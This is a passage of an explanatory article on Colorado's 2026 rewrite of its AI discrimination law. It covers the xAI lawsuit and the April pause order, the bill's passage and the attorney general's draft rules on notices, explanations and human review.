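| Employer, after the rejection | The main reasons; how far the software contributed; the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the software's role, and how to ask for its name, its maker and the data used |
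| If the applicant objects | Correction of data; an appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Correction of data but not of the score; human review if commercially reasonable |

The new law is fairly good for this applicant. She would learn that software had influenced the rejection, and she could ask what data it had used, find the false gap and have it corrected. But the act does not require the employer to give the main reasons, so she might have to work out for herself that the gap was the problem.

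An applicant's right to a review depends on what is "commercially reasonable", which the act does not define. An employer with 4,000 applicants for one job would probably say it could not review them all. It would have a harder time refusing a review to an applicant who had already shown her file was wrong.

Now suppose that the software reads her résumé correctly but ranks older applicants lower. The testing disclosures and yearly assessments in the 2024 act might have revealed this before she applied. SB 26-189 doesn't require either company to check for it. The notice would cover her own data but not how younger applicants fared, so she might never suspect that her age had counted against her.

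If she did sue under existing discrimination law and won, the court could hold the vendor responsible for its share, because the employer had used the software as the vendor intended. Rodriguez told The Sum & Substance that he had wanted developers to test their algorithms for discrimination, but that the liability section would give them a reason to prevent harm before they sold a product. That incentive is weaker than a testing requirement would be, because it depends on rejected people finding out enough to sue.

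Law and the Workplace (2026), a blog by employment lawyers, welcomed the March draft as good news for employers because it removed the requirements for risk programs, assessments and discrimination reports. But it advised employers to keep preparing for June 30, since legislators might not pass the draft.

### xAI's lawsuit and the order of April 27

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9 to block the 2024 act, before any legislator had introduced the draft as a bill. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the company argued that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to fit views the state preferred. xAI also made claims about due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far a state can burden interstate trade.

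The free speech argument fits a chatbot that answers political questions better than it fits software that ranks résumés. The duty of care covered xAI's model only where someone used it as a high-risk system.

The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) said this appeared to be the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since Trump's executive order of December 2025. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said the act threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

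Weiser did not fight over the 2024 act. He and xAI asked the court to pause the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a revised version of their request on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) is two pages long and has three main terms:

- Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction. This covers the 2024 act and any law that replaced or amended it in the 2026 session.
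- xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under whichever law applies, and must amend its complaint if necessary.
- All other deadlines in the case are suspended until the court has ruled on the request.

Published accounts of the order disagree. Chung approved an agreement that nobody opposed, and he did not consider whether the act was constitutional. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) incorrectly called the order a temporary restraining order, which a judge issues to prevent immediate harm while considering a dispute. The order protects every company from enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) correctly reported, but Jenner & Block wrote that the agreement protected only xAI.

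The order applies to violations based on when they occur, so the attorney general cannot later penalize a company for something it did during the protected period.

Weiser gave up little when he agreed in April not to enforce the 2024 act, because he had not written rules for it and legislators were expected to replace it within weeks. StateScoop reported that the parties wanted to pause the suit while the state reconsidered the law. But Weiser's agreement also covered any replacement law, and nobody had introduced one yet.

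### Thirteen days in May

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on Friday, May 1, four days after the order and less than two weeks before the session ended. The 2024 act was still due to start on June 30, but the state could no longer penalize anyone for violating it that summer, so business groups had less to fear from a failed bill than in March. They still supported the compromise, which suggests that the deadline was not their only reason for doing so.

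FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the bill on May 7 and the House on May 9. Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026) dates final passage to May 12, the day before adjournment. Polis signed the bill on May 14. CBS News reported that it was the first bill he signed after the session and that it had broad support from both parties.

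The list of sponsors on the signed act shows how much the opposing sides had come to agree. Nineteen of the 35 senators sponsored it, including Baisley, who had tried to repeal the 2024 act, and Lindstedt, who had led the push for a delay in the House before moving to the Senate. Bridges also sponsored it, despite having lost his committee seat over Rodriguez's previous bill. The House sponsors included Titone, who had blocked the May 2025 delay by speaking at length, and Carter, who had worked with Lindstedt on the rival bill that August.

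Legislators gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half an extra position. The new law has fewer duties to check than the 2024 act, but it still applies to thousands of employers, landlords and lenders. The office will therefore probably depend heavily on complaints.

The signed text replaces the 2024 act on January 1, 2027, but does not separately repeal the old duties before June 30, 2026, when they were due to begin. Read literally, it left those duties in effect for the second half of 2026. Nobody seems to have treated them as binding, however, and the April order would have kept Weiser from enforcing them.

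Business and consumer groups both gave the bill restrained praise. Liz Peetz, a Comcast vice president who took part in the negotiations, said more businesses could now call the proposal "slightly better than 205", meaning the 2024 act. She thought companies of any size could meet its requirements and that liability had been the hardest issue to settle. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, the coalition formed in March, was "cautiously optimistic" because the bill offered a way to hold developers and their customers accountable.

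Rodriguez described the rewrite as "more just like a notice bill" and admitted it lacked things he and the consumer groups had wanted. He denied writing it to satisfy the federal government and said he thought xAI's suit had no merit.

EPIC noted that the new law removed many of the provisions xAI was challenging, which could make some or all of its claims moot. xAI would find it harder to argue that a law that mainly requires notices forces changes to a model's outputs. It could still object to having to disclose information, but it would need to rewrite much of its complaint.

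EPIC was less happy with how the law protected consumers. In July, EPIC (2026) joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking Weiser to use his rules to close loopholes in the law.

### The attorney general's rules

Much of the law's practical effect depends on those rules. The act requires rules on explanations, corrections and human review, and allows rules defining "materially influence". According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, Weiser's office took informal comments until July 13, published draft rules on August 11 and planned to circulate a revision by September 23, ahead of a hearing on October 26. The same rules cover a separate 2026 law on chatbots, which requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine.

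The August draft gave the public two tests for "materially influence" to choose between. Fisher Phillips warned employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that the choice would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

The draft also went beyond the statute by requiring a company to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision. A vague reference to "internal policies" would not be enough, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The 2024 act had required the main reasons, but the working group and the legislature both left that requirement out of the rewrite. The rule would help the applicant with the false gap in her résumé more than almost anything in the statute. Companies can fairly object that Weiser is restoring a requirement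 they had negotiated to remove, although the legislature told him to make sure consumers get meaningful information.

The revised draft came out on October 6, about two weeks later than planned. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the test Weiser had chosen but objected to a presumption attached to it. If a decision-maker has reviewed a tool's output about a person, and the decision is consistent with that output, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. The company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial information.

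Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter will often agree with an accurate tool. Agreement alone does prove little, but only the employer knows how the recruiter reached the decision, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence. New York City's experience with its hiring law also shows the risk of letting employers judge whether a score mattered.

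The Chamber had a better case on sources of data. The draft would require a company to name each data broker, school, court or former employer that supplied information about a person, and would presume that the company knew where its vendors had obtained their data. Crenshaw argued that the statute's phrase "types, categories, and sources" requires only categories of sources. That reading is strained, because a category of data, such as income, is different from its source. But the statute limits this duty to information that the developer has supplied, so presuming that the company knows more seems to go too far.

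The statute requires a human reviewer to be trained, to have the authority to override the decision, to consider primary evidence, to understand the tool's limitations and not to default to its output. His objection to the rules on human review understates the law, because he wrote that it requires only the training and the authority to override.

Under the October draft, a rejected applicant could obtain her final rank or score on request, but could not demand that the company correct it. The Chamber wanted companies to disclose only the categories of data behind the score, and warned that people could use scores to work out how a model operates. One applicant's rank would reveal almost nothing about a hiring model, but the risk is more serious for fraud scores because criminals could submit many applications and compare the results.

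Weiser's power to define "materially influence" may also be open to challenge because of an apparent drafting error. The act made certain rulemaking powers effective on the day Polis signed it, but it cites a clause about adding parties to lawsuits where it should have listed this power. The power therefore seems to begin only on January 1. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) also relies on Weiser's general authority to write rules under the consumer protection act, which probably solves the problem.

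### Requests for more time

Companies soon asked for another delay. AFSA (2026), the lenders' association, said in September that its members would need considerably more time than the schedule allowed, even under the most efficient approach. The Chamber asked Weiser to wait at least 12 months after publishing the final rules before applying them, or to provide a grace period or phase in the requirements. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups also asked for more time at the October 26 hearing.

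They have a reasonable complaint about the details. A company can post a general notice without waiting for the rules, but it can't finish its rejection letters until it knows what the letters must include, and it may find out only days before the law takes effect. The case for a full year is weaker, because companies have had the statute since May and are also asking Weiser to remove many of the requirements they say they need time for.

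Weiser kept the January date. In a letter with the October draft, his office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber replied that such a statement does not bind the office and gives businesses nothing firm to plan around. The statement is especially unreliable because term limits require Weiser to leave office in January, so his successor will decide which violations are egregious. Weiser probably could not have granted the whole request anyway, since the legislature set the start date in the statute and an attorney general cannot change it by rule.

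Consumer groups thought the rules already gave companies too much room. EPIC called them a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing that many would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1, 2027 as the start date, the same day that California's rules on automated decisions take effect. Weiser does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December, so xAI's 28 days to request an injunction had apparently not begun. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned that the lawsuit could delay the new law. The April order postpones the penalties but not the start date. If Weiser adopts the rules on December 31, xAI will have until January 28 to request an injunction, and the court will then need time to decide.

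Companies will therefore owe people notices, explanations and human review from New Year's Day, but the state won't be able to punish violations for at least several weeks, and probably months. The order does not affect private discrimination suits, so a rejected applicant who suspects bias can sue under the older laws in the meantime.
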